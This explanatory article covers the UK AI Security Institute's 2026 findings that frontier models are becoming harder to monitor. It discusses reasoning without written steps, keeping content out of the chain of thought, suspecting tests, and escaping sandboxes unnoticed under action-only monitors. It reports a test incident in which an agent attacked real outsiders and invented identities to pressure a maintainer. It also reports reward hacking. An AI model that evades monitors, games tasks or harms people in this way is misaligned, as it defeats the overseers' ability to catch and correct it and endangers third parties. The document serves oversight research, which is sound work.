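# The UK AI Security Institute's December 2026 conclusions on overseeing AI that is harder to monitor

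## What the institute published and what monitoring an AI agent means

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research body that tests frontier AI models, the most capable systems from companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. On 2 December 2026 it reported that these models are becoming harder to monitor. People who run AI systems rely on monitoring to notice serious mistakes and unauthorised actions in time to stop them. The finding therefore affects how far people can trust these systems to work unsupervised for long periods.

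The British government launched the AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, originally as the AI Safety Institute. AISI describes itself as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tasked with informing governments about the risks of advanced AI. By December 2025 it had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It tests some models before their developers release them, and can run them with safety filters off, which ordinary customers cannot do. It does not set rules for the companies whose models it tests. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements".

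The December publication has three parts. AISI's blog post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), summarises the findings, compares them with what others have reported and discusses the consequences for oversight. The technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and six colleagues (2026), presents the evidence. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) introduces the subject to newcomers.

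"Monitorability" is the central term in all three, and they define it in slightly different ways. The blog post defines it as the extent to which monitors can catch a particular AI system. The primer defines it more broadly, as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. The narrow definition is well suited to measurement, because a tester can give a model a forbidden task and count how often a monitor catches it. The broad definition also covers unintentional errors. Under both definitions, monitorability depends on the system being monitored as well as on the monitor, so a monitor that works well on one model may do badly on its successor.

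### One task, from request to review

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code interpreter. Suppose a software company asks an agent to find out why an automated test of its billing program keeps failing, and to fix the fault. Arrangements differ between companies, but in this example the agent first writes out its reasoning about where the fault may lie. It then issues a tool call, a structured request to do something such as open a file or rerun the test. The company's software carries out the request and returns the output, which the agent reads and reasons about before issuing its next call. A job like this can take dozens or hundreds of rounds, and nobody at the company is likely to read them as they happen.

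A monitor checks what an AI agent does. It can be ordinary security software that watches network traffic, but the December texts are mostly about using a second AI model to review the agent's work. This model receives a running transcript of the instructions, tool calls and outputs, and in some set-ups the agent's written reasoning too, and judges whether the latest step looks wrong.

AISI's primer lists three kinds of trouble that a good monitor can detect, and the billing task could produce any of them. The agent might make a mistake, such as deleting a folder of customer records that it mistook for temporary files. It might attempt an unauthorised action, such as trying to log in to the live payments database with an administrator's password it came across. Or it might pursue a strategy that nobody approved, such as rewriting the test so that it passes even though the fault remains.

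Once the monitor raises a flag, the surrounding system has to respond. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) lists the main options: block the step, replace it with a safer one, or send it for closer review. In the billing case, a sensible design would hold the database login until an engineer had reviewed it, because the damage could be hard to undo. The edit to the test could wait in a queue for someone to check before the company accepted the finished work.

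So the human comes in late and sees mainly what the monitor has flagged. If the monitor misses a bad step, no one may ever look at it. If it flags too many harmless ones, reviewers can't keep up, although Korbak and colleagues point out that false alarms matter less where the system can easily have the agent try the step again. A monitor that checks each step before the software executes it can prevent harm, while one that reads the logs an hour later can only limit the harm or help to explain it.

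The evaluation group METR noted in January 2026, in *Early work on monitorability evaluations*, that AI companies, outside organisations and governments already use AI monitors during training, evaluation and deployment. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) write that AI monitors are now the main way frontier AI companies oversee the agents their staff use. The companies often build these monitors from their own internal models.

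### Reading the actions, and reading the reasoning

Action-only monitoring covers only an agent's tool calls and outputs. That is enough to detect some misbehaviour, such as the attempt to log in to the payments database, which is clearly wrong whatever the agent was thinking. The edit to the test is harder to judge, because engineers routinely correct faulty tests and an honest repair could look much the same.

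A monitor that also reads the chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it acts or answers, has more evidence. It might find the model reasoning that the real fault is hard to locate and that a weaker test will pass. The model writes this before it makes the edit, so the system can step in before anything has changed. Korbak and colleagues cite model reasoning that contained the phrases "Let's hack" and "Let's sabotage", and a case in which a model had been fooled by instructions planted on a web page: "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

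A model might write down a plan that its developers would want to stop, partly because of how it processes text. Nearly all frontier models use an architecture called the Transformer, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. For each token, information passes upward through a fixed stack of layers and cannot go back down within that pass. If a chain of reasoning has more steps than the stack can hold, the model has to write some of it out as text and read it back as input for the next token, using the text as working memory. Because models learn language from human writing, people can by default read this text. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalised reasoning property. Their strongest argument for monitoring is that if the most serious harms need long planning, some of that planning should appear in the text.

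Models also tend to reason in writing on tasks that they could often do without it, and a monitor can use that reasoning as long as this tendency lasts. Training helps too, because developers commonly reward a reasoning model for its final result without directly grading the written reasoning. The reasoning is therefore under less pressure than the answer to look harmless.

Need is the stronger of these two grounds, but it covers only tasks that are too hard for the model to do without writing out its reasoning. It covers fewer tasks as models learn to solve harder problems without written steps, an ability AISI's December tests measured. Korbak and colleagues also concede that some dangerous actions take little reasoning, and that even on a hard task, the model might write out only the innocent part of its reasoning and do the incriminating part internally.

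Still, OpenAI's paper *Monitoring Monitorability* found that chain-of-thought monitoring, which reads the agent's reasoning, did better than action-only monitoring in practical settings. Longer chains of thought were typically easier to monitor. The researchers also set weak monitors to watch strong agents, a likely situation when a company's newest model is its best. A weak monitor caught more when it had more computing time to think, and the gain from extra time was steeper when it could read the agent's reasoning.

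### A warning in 2025 and a forecast in 2026

Korbak and colleagues published their paper in July 2025. They came from AISI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, METR and several other organisations, and wrote in a personal capacity. They called chain-of-thought monitoring a "new and fragile opportunity", arguing that it was already useful but that developers could lose it through choices made for other reasons.

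They described several ways this could happen. Heavier use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results, might make the reasoning less legible as English, because the reward doesn't depend on whether a human can follow it. Developers might train the reasoning text directly to make it shorter or more presentable, which could teach models to write reasoning that no longer reflects how they reach decisions. Because the same internal machinery produces the reasoning and the answer, training the answer to please people can also alter the reasoning. New architectures might let models reason at length in internal numerical states, without needing text. The authors asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and weigh them when deciding whether to train or release a model. In 2025 most of this was a warning about what might come, and they said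 nobody yet knew how much pressure the reasoning could take and remain monitorable.

AISI took the question further in May 2026 with *Loss of Oversight*, a forecast by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues. They interviewed 25 experts from AI developers, government, non-governmental organisations and academia, reviewed the literature and did their own analysis. The paper covers oversight as a whole, which includes auditing a model before release, monitoring it in use and investigating incidents afterwards. The researchers examined five sources of evidence: a model's behaviour, its chain of thought, its internal computations, the form in which it stores memories, and training that aims to make it more honest. For each, they asked which properties of present systems overseers depend on and how those properties might disappear.

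They found more than twenty such routes, and concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. In their ratings, "likely" means a 55 to 75 per cent chance that a given problem reaches the stated severity before AI fully automates AI research and development, according to the summary that Taylor posted on the forum LessWrong. According to the same summary, chain of thought is "currently the most informative monitoring signal", while action-only monitoring provides a minimum level of oversight that is adequate where a harmful act is obviously incriminating but insufficient by itself.

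This was a forecast of decline from a fairly good position. AISI wrote in its plain-language account, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, that existing techniques "largely work well for today's AI systems". On LessWrong, Taylor gave a personal verdict of "Not great, not terrible" and wrote that people can usually catch AI systems when they deliberately do bad things. The experts also disagreed on points that matter a good deal to the forecast: whether architectures that reason without text will become dominant, and whether watching actions, with safeguards that block or reverse suspicious ones, will be enough to prevent harm.

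Interviews can establish what informed people expect, but not whether it is happening. AISI noted that many of the relevant properties are not routinely tracked, so some loss of oversight could go unnoticed. The report recommended that developers start tracking these properties. AISI tracked them in its own pre-release tests, and the December report is the result.

### The incident in AISI's own tests

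Between the forecast and the measurements, AISI reported a failure of its own. In July 2026 it was testing how well seven models could attack simulated computer networks. Each agent had to solve a security challenge, such as retrieving a protected piece of data. To see the most the models could do, AISI gave them open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, describes 19 actions outside the scope of the test, in 10 of the 122 runs. These actions targeted real people and organisations on the internet.

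Seventeen of the 19 came from one model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, and the other two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs, about one in five. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented several online identities to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it admitted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided through human vigilance.

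The agents' actions took place between 25 and 28 July, but AISI was alerted only on the morning of the 28th, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving a test system. Staff shut down every run within an hour. No monitor had been reviewing the agents' steps as they took them, and AISI accepted that a purpose-built one could have flagged or blocked the behaviour sooner. It paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, and by 1 October it had added real-time monitoring and tighter internet controls, as it explained in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

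The one-in-five rate does not show how often Mythos 5 would do this elsewhere. The filters were off, nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe it could not solve the task within the rules. Some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed. AISI could not say how likely such behaviour is in other conditions, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional scenario.

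That last uncertainty led to a second investigation. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the evaluation as a simulation and studied the model's chain of thought. Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and gave invalid justifications for thinking so. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when the researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies. A monitor can read this reasoning, but the reasoning includes an excuse for the attack, and the researchers warned that this could make monitoring more difficult.

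AISI saw the incident as one of several in 2026 that showed why oversight has become urgent. In December it argued that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, so safety increasingly depends on seeing what agents do and being able to reconstruct it afterwards. Taylor and colleagues concluded in the technical report that many of the properties that monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected. The technology desk of the Chinese news site ifeng reported that AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trends will reverse by themselves (凤凰网科技, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？*, 2026).

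## What the institute measured and how far the results reach

AISI's first pre-release test of a model's monitorability was of Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model includes AISI's conclusions. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) included AISI's findings on GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable broadly released model. The December report adds newer models, including Claude Mythos 5.2. 凤凰网科技 published the report's main figures within a day.

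The tests cover how hard a problem a model can solve without writing out its reasoning, how well it can keep particular content out of the reasoning it does write, how often it gets past a monitor that sees only its actions, and how often it suspects it is being tested. AISI tells the model what to do and records whether it can, except when measuring suspicion. Those results therefore measure ability, and don't show how often, if ever, a model would hide something in ordinary use without being told to.

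### Solving problems without written steps

AISI tests how much a model can work out internally by giving it mathematics problems to answer without any written working. Each problem's difficulty is an estimate of how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技, while no model that AISI had tested earlier got beyond about 6 minutes.

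The minutes refer to the length of the problems, not the time the model takes, and Astra doesn't necessarily solve every problem of that length. OpenAI's system card calls AISI's September measure a "50%-reliability time horizon", the problem length at which a model gets half the answers right. Researchers usually find this length by plotting a model's success rate against the time people need, fitting a falling S-shaped curve and reading off where it crosses 50 per cent. If AISI used the same definition in December, Astra would fail about half of the 40-minute problems.

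In September, AISI added the caveat that Astra could have recalled answers instead of working them out if some of the problems, or close copies of them, were in its training data. OpenAI's card records AISI's view that there was "some chance" this had inflated the estimate, but gives no figure for how much.

An independent team tested Astra on a much wider range of tasks. Its LessWrong post, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* ("no-CoT" means without a chain of thought), used 37 sets of tasks from the team's earlier paper, *Think Fast*. The team put Astra's horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes. It considered this in line with an earlier AISI estimate of 30 minutes, based only on mathematics. On the team's own competition mathematics problems, the horizon was about 24 minutes (95 per cent confidence interval 17 to 41), so AISI's December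 figure is near the top of that interval. Astra answered 77 per cent of these problems correctly, compared with 39 per cent for GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model.

Memorised mathematics problems are unlikely to explain the whole jump, because Astra also improved on very different material. Its accuracy rose from 28 to 92 per cent on ARC-AGI-1, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles, and from 36 to 85 per cent on 97 open-ended problems that the team labels "strategic scheming", which sounds closer to what overseers worry about.

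The team's overall estimate is much less reliable than these comparisons. Astra scored 98 per cent or more on ten of the 37 sets, so the team had too few hard tasks to show where the model starts to fail. A curve fitted to the real results on the short-answer tasks gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, with practically no upper limit on the estimate. The team then added ten imaginary sets of tasks that would take people between 2 and 96 hours and assumed that Astra would get all of them wrong, which cut the estimate to 19 minutes.

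One commenter objected that the data did not justify this assumption, and that Astra might well solve about half of any new tasks in the range of two to four hours. The commenter preferred to say that Astra has no well-defined horizon, and that if it had one it would be "somewhere north of 8 minutes". The variation between tasks supports this view. Where the team could calculate a separate horizon for a set of tasks, it ranged from 15 seconds, for a type of number puzzle, to 2.6 hours. The median was two or three minutes, excluding the tasks Astra had already mastered. The overall horizon also depends on the success rate chosen, dropping from 19 minutes at 50 per cent to about a minute and a half at 80 per cent, even with the imaginary tasks included.

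It's safest, then, to treat AISI's 40 minutes as a result about competition mathematics. The direction of change is much clearer than the exact figure, since Astra matched or beat GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 sets. The change also came faster than the team expected. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and estimated 30 minutes by the end of the decade, but OpenAI released Astra in September 2026. This may be one of the properties Taylor and colleagues had in mind when they wrote that some were weakening faster than they had anticipated.

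Commenters on the post disagreed about how much harm a model could plan in that much unwritten thought. One argued that even four minutes of human-equivalent planning is enough to consider escaping and to pick a first step that looks harmless, and that an agent on a long task could do this repeatedly. Another thought that 15 minutes to an hour was too little for real long-term planning or for evading good monitors, provided that the AI companies are competent, which this commenter doubted. A mathematics test can't settle the disagreement, because an agent trying to sabotage a project would also have to gather information and react to what it found, which competition problems don't require.

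The post also describes a small experiment in which the team added filler text, a count from 1 to 500, to the prompt. Astra's accuracy on competition mathematics rose by 12 percentage points, presumably because the extra text let the model do more internal computation. A monitor reading the filler would have seen only numbers in order, so more text does not always give a monitor more evidence.

### Keeping content out of the reasoning

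Models still write out a great deal of reasoning, and AISI wanted to know how far they can control what goes into it, which researchers call chain-of-thought controllability. In June it used a test from *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, a paper by Chen and colleagues. The model answers difficult questions from three well-known collections and also receives an instruction about its reasoning, such as to avoid a certain word. The score is the share of responses in which it complies. Mythos 5 complied 64 per cent of the time. Two earlier models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8, complied 78 and 30 per cent of the time respectively, so a newer model does not always have more control.

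The scores depend heavily on how testers word the prompt. AISI found that better wording produced much higher scores for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, but not for Mythos Preview. Anthropic had used the original wording when it tested Opus 4.8 for an earlier system card. When it switched to AISI's improved wording, Mythos 5 gained more than any other model it tested. A low score may therefore mean only that nobody has yet found the right prompt. Better prompts could also account for part of an apparent rise between model generations, unless testers try the new wording on the older models too, as AISI did in June.

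In December AISI reported that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning. They still struggle to keep doing this when the reasoning runs to tens of thousands of words, a weakness AISI had also noticed in Astra in September. Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to slip. Suppose, for illustration, that a model has a 5 per cent chance of breaking its instruction in any thousand words. If the slips are independent, its chance of getting through 30,000 words without one is about 21 per cent. Real slips probably come in clusters, which would improve the model's chances somewhat, but a monitor may need only one slip to raise a flag.

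Avoiding a word is also much easier than concealing an aim. A model can replace a forbidden word with a synonym, but if it needs written reasoning to pursue a forbidden aim, it has to refer to that aim somehow or disguise each step that depends on it. In the test, the researchers also told the model to leave something out, so the omission wasn't the model's own idea. 凤凰网科技 notes that AISI limits its finding to tests with explicit instructions and gives no figure for how common such omissions are in actual use.

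This ability is more worrying when combined with unwritten reasoning, because a model can easily leave out a step that it never needed to write down. AISI concluded in September that the two together could enable Astra to evade monitoring. But it had not directly tested whether Astra does so, had run out of time to finish testing Astra as an agent, and made "no claims about the overall monitorability of the model".

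AISI also looked at whether people can follow Astra's reasoning. Astra reasons in a more compressed style than OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and uses more unclear phrases. AISI could generally understand the reasoning, and expected some of these phrases to make sense to a reader who knew the context. However, it had examined only single exchanges, and had preliminary evidence that the reasoning may become harder to read later in a long task.

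Access was a more practical problem. OpenAI's interface for outside users provides summaries of the model's reasoning, but up to 80 per cent of them were missing in long simulated cyber tasks. AISI planned to use such summaries to monitor its own cyber evaluations, the kind of test that went wrong in July, and warned that gaps this large could undermine that monitoring. OpenAI could fix this without changing the model, unlike the problem of Astra's growing abilities.

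### Suspecting a test

In 96 per cent of runs of one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

The 96 per cent figure includes every run in which the model raised the possibility that it was in a test, even if it then dismissed the idea, or decided that it probably was in a test and carried on exactly as before. Such results also vary a good deal with the scenario and with what the testers count. The news site Forkast reported that Apollo Research, another group that evaluates AI models, found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. The two groups tested different models in different settings, so these figures do not show that Mythos 5.2 is more than twice as suspicious as Astra.

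If AISI counted only suspicions that the model wrote down, the true share could be higher. Anthropic reported that the previous version, Mythos 5, did not always mention its awareness of being tested. Models may also write differently when they know about a monitor. OpenAI found in its own tests that agents write noticeably less reasoning after being told that a monitor is watching.

Evaluation awareness matters because a model that behaves better when it suspects a test will look safer than it is. AISI found in December that models sometimes change their behaviour according to whether a monitor is watching them. In June, it gave Mythos 5 impossible tasks to see whether the model would cheat or deceive. AISI could not draw confident conclusions from the results, partly because it lacked time and partly because it worried that the model had recognised the tests.

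Suspicion can also lead testers to overestimate the danger. In AISI's July incident, Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the real people it was targeting belonged to the test, and a model that thinks nothing around it is real may do things it would otherwise avoid. So the 96 per cent is a reason to be cautious about any behaviour AISI observed in that test, but it doesn't show whether the test overstated or understated the danger.

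This problem affects the tests of ability less, because a model that succeeds at a task has shown that it can do it, whether or not it believed it was being tested. Failures are harder to interpret, because a model that suspects a test could deliberately hold back, and testers would then underestimate its ability.

### Getting past a monitor that reads only actions

Besides testing abilities that might help a model escape notice, AISI tested models against actual monitors. In June it used ControlArena, a set of simulated tasks in which an agent has ordinary work to do and also tries to complete a harmful side task undetected. Against a weak action-only monitor, Mythos 5 succeeded at the side task more than 60 per cent of the time. The monitor scored below 60 per cent on AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one.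 Random guessing would score 50 per cent, so the monitor was little better than chance.

A stronger monitor did substantially better, though it still missed some cases. The June test also showed that Mythos 5 could often complete both tasks without any written reasoning, but its attacks then tended to be less subtle.

AISI judged Mythos 5 better able to carry out side tasks undetected than either Mythos Preview or Opus 4.8. Anthropic agreed that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models, but in its own sabotage tests, Mythos 5 was less capable of covert work than Mythos Preview. Anthropic thought differences in the tasks and the monitoring set-up most likely explained the disagreement. AISI had warned that it used simple stand-in tasks, made only limited efforts to improve the performance of the model and the monitors, and did not reproduce Anthropic's real monitoring.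 Because the two teams ranked Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview in opposite orders, small differences in a single test deserve little weight.

The December test produced a larger difference. AISI had models try to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach and do, under action-only monitoring. In the least protected of the simulated sandboxes, 45 per cent of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alert. The figure was below 15 per cent for earlier models and 32 per cent for the newest model tested, which AISI identifies only by the codename DERWENT. AISI has not said who makes DERWENT. The test used a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards switched off.

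The 45 per cent figure excludes the runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to take part, which were 64 per cent of the total. Out of 100 runs, it would refuse 64 and escape unnoticed in about 16, which is 45 per cent of the remaining 36. In the other 20 or so, it would either fail to escape or set off an alert.

| Model | Unnoticed escapes, as a share of attempts | Refusals, as a share of all runs | Unnoticed escapes, as a share of all runs |
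|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier models | Under 15% | Not reported | Under 15% |
| DERWENT | 32% | Not reported | 32% at most |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 45% | 64% | About 16% |

Both percentages are correct. A developer that wants to know how well its monitor would cope with a model that was trying to escape should use the 45 per cent, because a refusal doesn't test the monitor. The 16 per cent better measures how often this version of the model, when asked to escape, got out of the sandbox unnoticed.

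It isn't clear that Mythos 5.2 did much worse than its predecessors on that second basis, because 凤凰网科技 gives no refusal rates for the other models. An earlier model that succeeded in 14 per cent of its attempts and never refused would have escaped unnoticed in 14 runs out of 100, nearly as many as Mythos 5.2. DERWENT would have escaped unnoticed more often than Mythos 5.2 unless it refused about half of its runs or more. The published figures are good evidence that newer models are better at escaping unnoticed when they try, but they don't show that unnoticed escapes have become more frequent.

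Even the comparison of skill has a weakness, because each model in effect chose which runs to attempt. If Mythos 5.2 tended to refuse tasks that looked especially difficult, the runs it attempted would be easier than average and the 45 per cent would overstate its skill. It could equally have refused the easy ones, in which case the figure would be too low. The refusals are also weak evidence of what a model would do on its own initiative. A request to break out of a sandbox is easy to recognise as improper, but an agent that found the sandbox in the way of its work might not treat leaving it as a separate decision.

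The independent team's task suite included a test of Astra as a monitor for possible sabotage, again without written reasoning of its own. With a false-alarm rate of 1.5 per cent, Astra caught 54 per cent of the harmful cases when it saw only the agent's actions and 99 per cent when it could also read the agent's reasoning. GPT-5.5 had done about as well, with 56 and 99 per cent, so Astra, the newer model, was no better at judging actions alone, at least in this test. The result can't be applied directly to AISI's sandbox, where the agents and the monitor were different, but it suggests that a company would catch far fewer harmful cases if its agents' reasoning stopped being informative.

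It is hard to say how the 45 per cent would translate to a company's own systems. The figure comes from the weakest sandbox, and a company might use a stronger one, a better monitor or several monitors at once. AISI acknowledges in its primer that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

The most encouraging result from December is that the monitor caught nearly all of the escape attempts that required the most complex actions, even though it had no access to the AI's reasoning. A complicated operation probably leaves more traces for a monitor to find, which fits AISI's view that monitoring still works where misbehaviour is hard to hide. Misbehaviour is most likely to go undetected when a few ordinary-looking steps and little thought are enough to do damage.

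## How a safety argument based on monitoring works and where it weakens

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. Engineers have long prepared them for nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms, and AI developers now write similar documents. In an early example, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of Anthropic's models taking unsanctioned actions that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

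A safety argument depends partly on where the agent is used. AISI points out in its primer that an agent can do more harm the more access it has and the higher the stakes of its task. A company could reasonably call the same model safe for drafting user manuals but unsafe for maintaining the payments database.

A developer can argue that a model is safe because it can't do serious harm, because it isn't inclined to, or because people would catch it and stop it in time. Most real safety cases combine these arguments. Worse monitoring weakens the last two. It makes people less likely to catch the model in time. It also weakens the case that the model isn't inclined to do harm, because much of the evidence for that usually comes from watching the model for a long time and seeing no harm.

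Taylor and colleagues noted in May that safety cases draw on properties they expected to erode, and that newer methods were not yet mature enough to take over.

### What has to be true for monitoring to keep people safe

The monitoring argument depends on five premises: the monitor covers the agent's activity, harmful behaviour leaves a visible trace, the monitor recognises that trace, a person or an automatic safeguard responds before the harm is done, and behaviour in tests predicts behaviour in use. The last premise is needed because most of the evidence for the other four comes from tests.

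Coverage is the share of an AI system's activity that a monitor reviews. In the billing example, an engineer might start the agent from an old server that nobody has connected to the monitor, and even a very good monitor would then miss what the agent does. AISI's December findings don't address this premise, because coverage depends on how a company sets up its systems and AISI was testing models. Outsiders know little about companies' coverage. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, examines monitoring that reviews an agent's work after the agent has acted. It recommends that companies report what fraction of model outputs they monitor in each type of deployment. As far as GovAI knew, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published anything about their offline monitoring.

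A single percentage for monitoring coverage could also mislead. A company that monitors 95 per cent of its agents' work has a serious gap if the other 5 per cent includes work by agents that can change the company's security settings. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) suggests that independent assessors check whether monitors cover "consequential agent activity".

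AISI's results bear most directly on the premise that harmful behaviour leaves a trace. As models get better at unwritten reasoning and at leaving content out of what they do write, a monitor has less to read. In the billing example, the edit to the test would still appear in the transcript, but the sentence in which the agent decides to hide the fault might not. The premise holds up much better for long or complicated misbehaviour, since the monitor in AISI's sandbox test caught nearly all the escape attempts that needed the most complex actions. According to 凤凰网科技, AISI says the range of misbehaviour that monitors can reliably find from actions or written reasoning alone may narrow.

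A trace is useful only if the monitor recognises it. The published figures for AISI's sandbox test don't separate unnoticed escapes that left nothing suspicious from those that left evidence the monitor misjudged. A company can fix misjudgement by using a better monitor, but that won't help when there is no evidence to detect. AISI's June test, in which a stronger monitor did substantially better than a weak one against the same model, suggests that at least some of the failures were misjudgements.

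A company recognises a genuine case in several stages and can miss it at any of them. The monitor flags a transcript, automatic filters select which flags a person will review, and the reviewer decides whether to escalate. If each stage keeps 90 per cent of the genuine cases, only about 73 per cent get through all three. According to GovAI, Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag staged attacks but not how many of those flags get through the later filters to a human. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently. GovAI finds this uninformative if employees notice only the obvious cases. This seems right, because a monitor could flag everything the employees flagged and still miss everything they missed.

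The safety argument also depends on how quickly a company would act on an alert, which AISI's sandbox figures don't measure because they only count alerts. In its July incident, staff acted within an hour of the alert, but some of the agents' actions were already up to three days old. Offline monitoring always has some delay of this kind, which is why GovAI wants companies to report the time between an attack and its detection. Whether the delay is tolerable depends on the harm, since a company can often repair sabotaged research code a week later but can't recall a stolen copy of a model.

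The premise that a model's behaviour in tests predicts its behaviour in use has two separate weaknesses. One is that models may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. Taylor and colleagues wrote in May that this was already threatening the validity of some audits, and AISI's December results on evaluation awareness add to that concern.

The other weakness is in how monitors are tested. To measure how much a monitor catches, a developer needs examples of harmful behaviour, and it has few real ones. GovAI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic therefore use synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to include the kind of thing a misaligned AI might do. A monitor's measured miss rate depends heavily on how the test is designed, according to AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (November 2026). A company therefore can't assume that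 a monitor will have the same detection rate in use within the company as it had in the test. One of GovAI's five recommendations concerns the realism of synthetic attacks, because the other reported figures mean little if the attacks are unrealistic.

### Apollo Research's six claims

Apollo Research has proposed a different way to divide the argument. A 19 November post by monika_j and Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, sets out six claims about detection that an independent evaluator working inside a company could test. The first, as they phrase it, is that monitors are deployed across all internal deployment contexts. This is a stricter form of the coverage premise. A single unmonitored context would refute it, so an evaluator with good access could check it without estimating a percentage.

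The second claim, about capability, is that monitors would detect a "rogue internal deployment" if one occurred. This is an AI system that runs on a company's own computers outside the company's control. The claim combines two of the premises above, that the rogue system leaves a trace and that the monitor recognises it. It could be true or false even at a company that has never had a rogue deployment, so the company can't establish it by pointing out that its monitors have never found one. Somebody has to stage a realistic case and see whether the monitors detect it.

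The five premises take for granted the third claim, that the monitors are trusted. Researchers usually call a model trusted when they have good reason to believe that it won't deliberately work against them. Companies often build monitors from their own internal models, and a monitor with the same undesirable aims as the agent might see the evidence and not report it. A high score on synthetic attacks wouldn't rule this out, because such a monitor could report the staged attacks and ignore the real ones. One remedy is to use an older, less capable model that people have more reason to trust, but then a weaker model has to judge a stronger one's work.

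All six of monika_j and Hobbhahn's claims focus on whether anyone would notice an agent that subverted a monitor and whether the company would disclose the incident appropriately. They deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and measures that block an action. A company could therefore satisfy the claims and still be unable to stop an agent it had noticed, so a safety case also needs the response premise. However, the claims cover disclosure, which the five premises omit. Without disclosure, outsiders who hear of no incidents can't tell whether there were none or the company kept them secret.

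A companion piece from October, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), covers the model's inclinations. It lists four claims a developer must be able to make with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely: training didn't reward the model for subverting its developers; strong evaluations suggest that the model has no propensity to do so; it never attempted subversion while the developer was using it internally; and if it had reasoned about subversion, the developer would have detected the reasoning.

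The last two claims are linked, since a company can know that no attempt took place only if it would have detected one. AISI's findings on unwritten and incomplete reasoning are evidence against the claim about detection. They therefore make it harder for a company to show that no model has attempted subversion, though they don't show that any model has done so.

### How many cases get through

This worked example shows how much a fall in detection matters. Its numbers are illustrative unless identified as measured.

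Suppose a company makes *n* agent runs, and the agent misbehaves seriously in a share *p* of them. The monitor covers a share *c* of the runs and detects a share *d* of the misbehaviour it covers. The company then has *n·p* bad runs. It catches a share *c·d* of these and misses the rest:

missed cases = *n·p*·(1 − *c·d*)

If an AI misbehaves in 1 in 10,000 runs, 100,000 runs will include ten bad ones on average. If monitoring covers 95 per cent of runs and detects 90 per cent of the bad runs it covers, the company catches 8.55 of the ten and misses 1.45. If the detection rate falls to 60 per cent, the company misses 4.3. The detection rate has dropped by a third, but the number of missed cases has roughly tripled because so few were missed to begin with.

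Improving the monitor cannot make up for incomplete coverage. Even if the monitor detected every bad run it covered, it would miss half a bad run in ten on average, because 5 per cent of runs are uncovered. A company willing to miss one of the ten would need a monitor that detects about 95 per cent of the bad runs it covers. METR suggested in January that measurements of monitors could inform how much monitoring an agent needs, and this kind of calculation would connect the two.

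In the independent team's test, GPT-6 Astra detected 54 per cent of attacks from actions alone and 99 per cent with the agent's reasoning. At those rates, the same formula implies that Astra would miss 4.9 of the ten bad runs without the reasoning and 0.6 with it, about an eightfold difference. Real attacks may be easier or harder to spot than the ones in that test.

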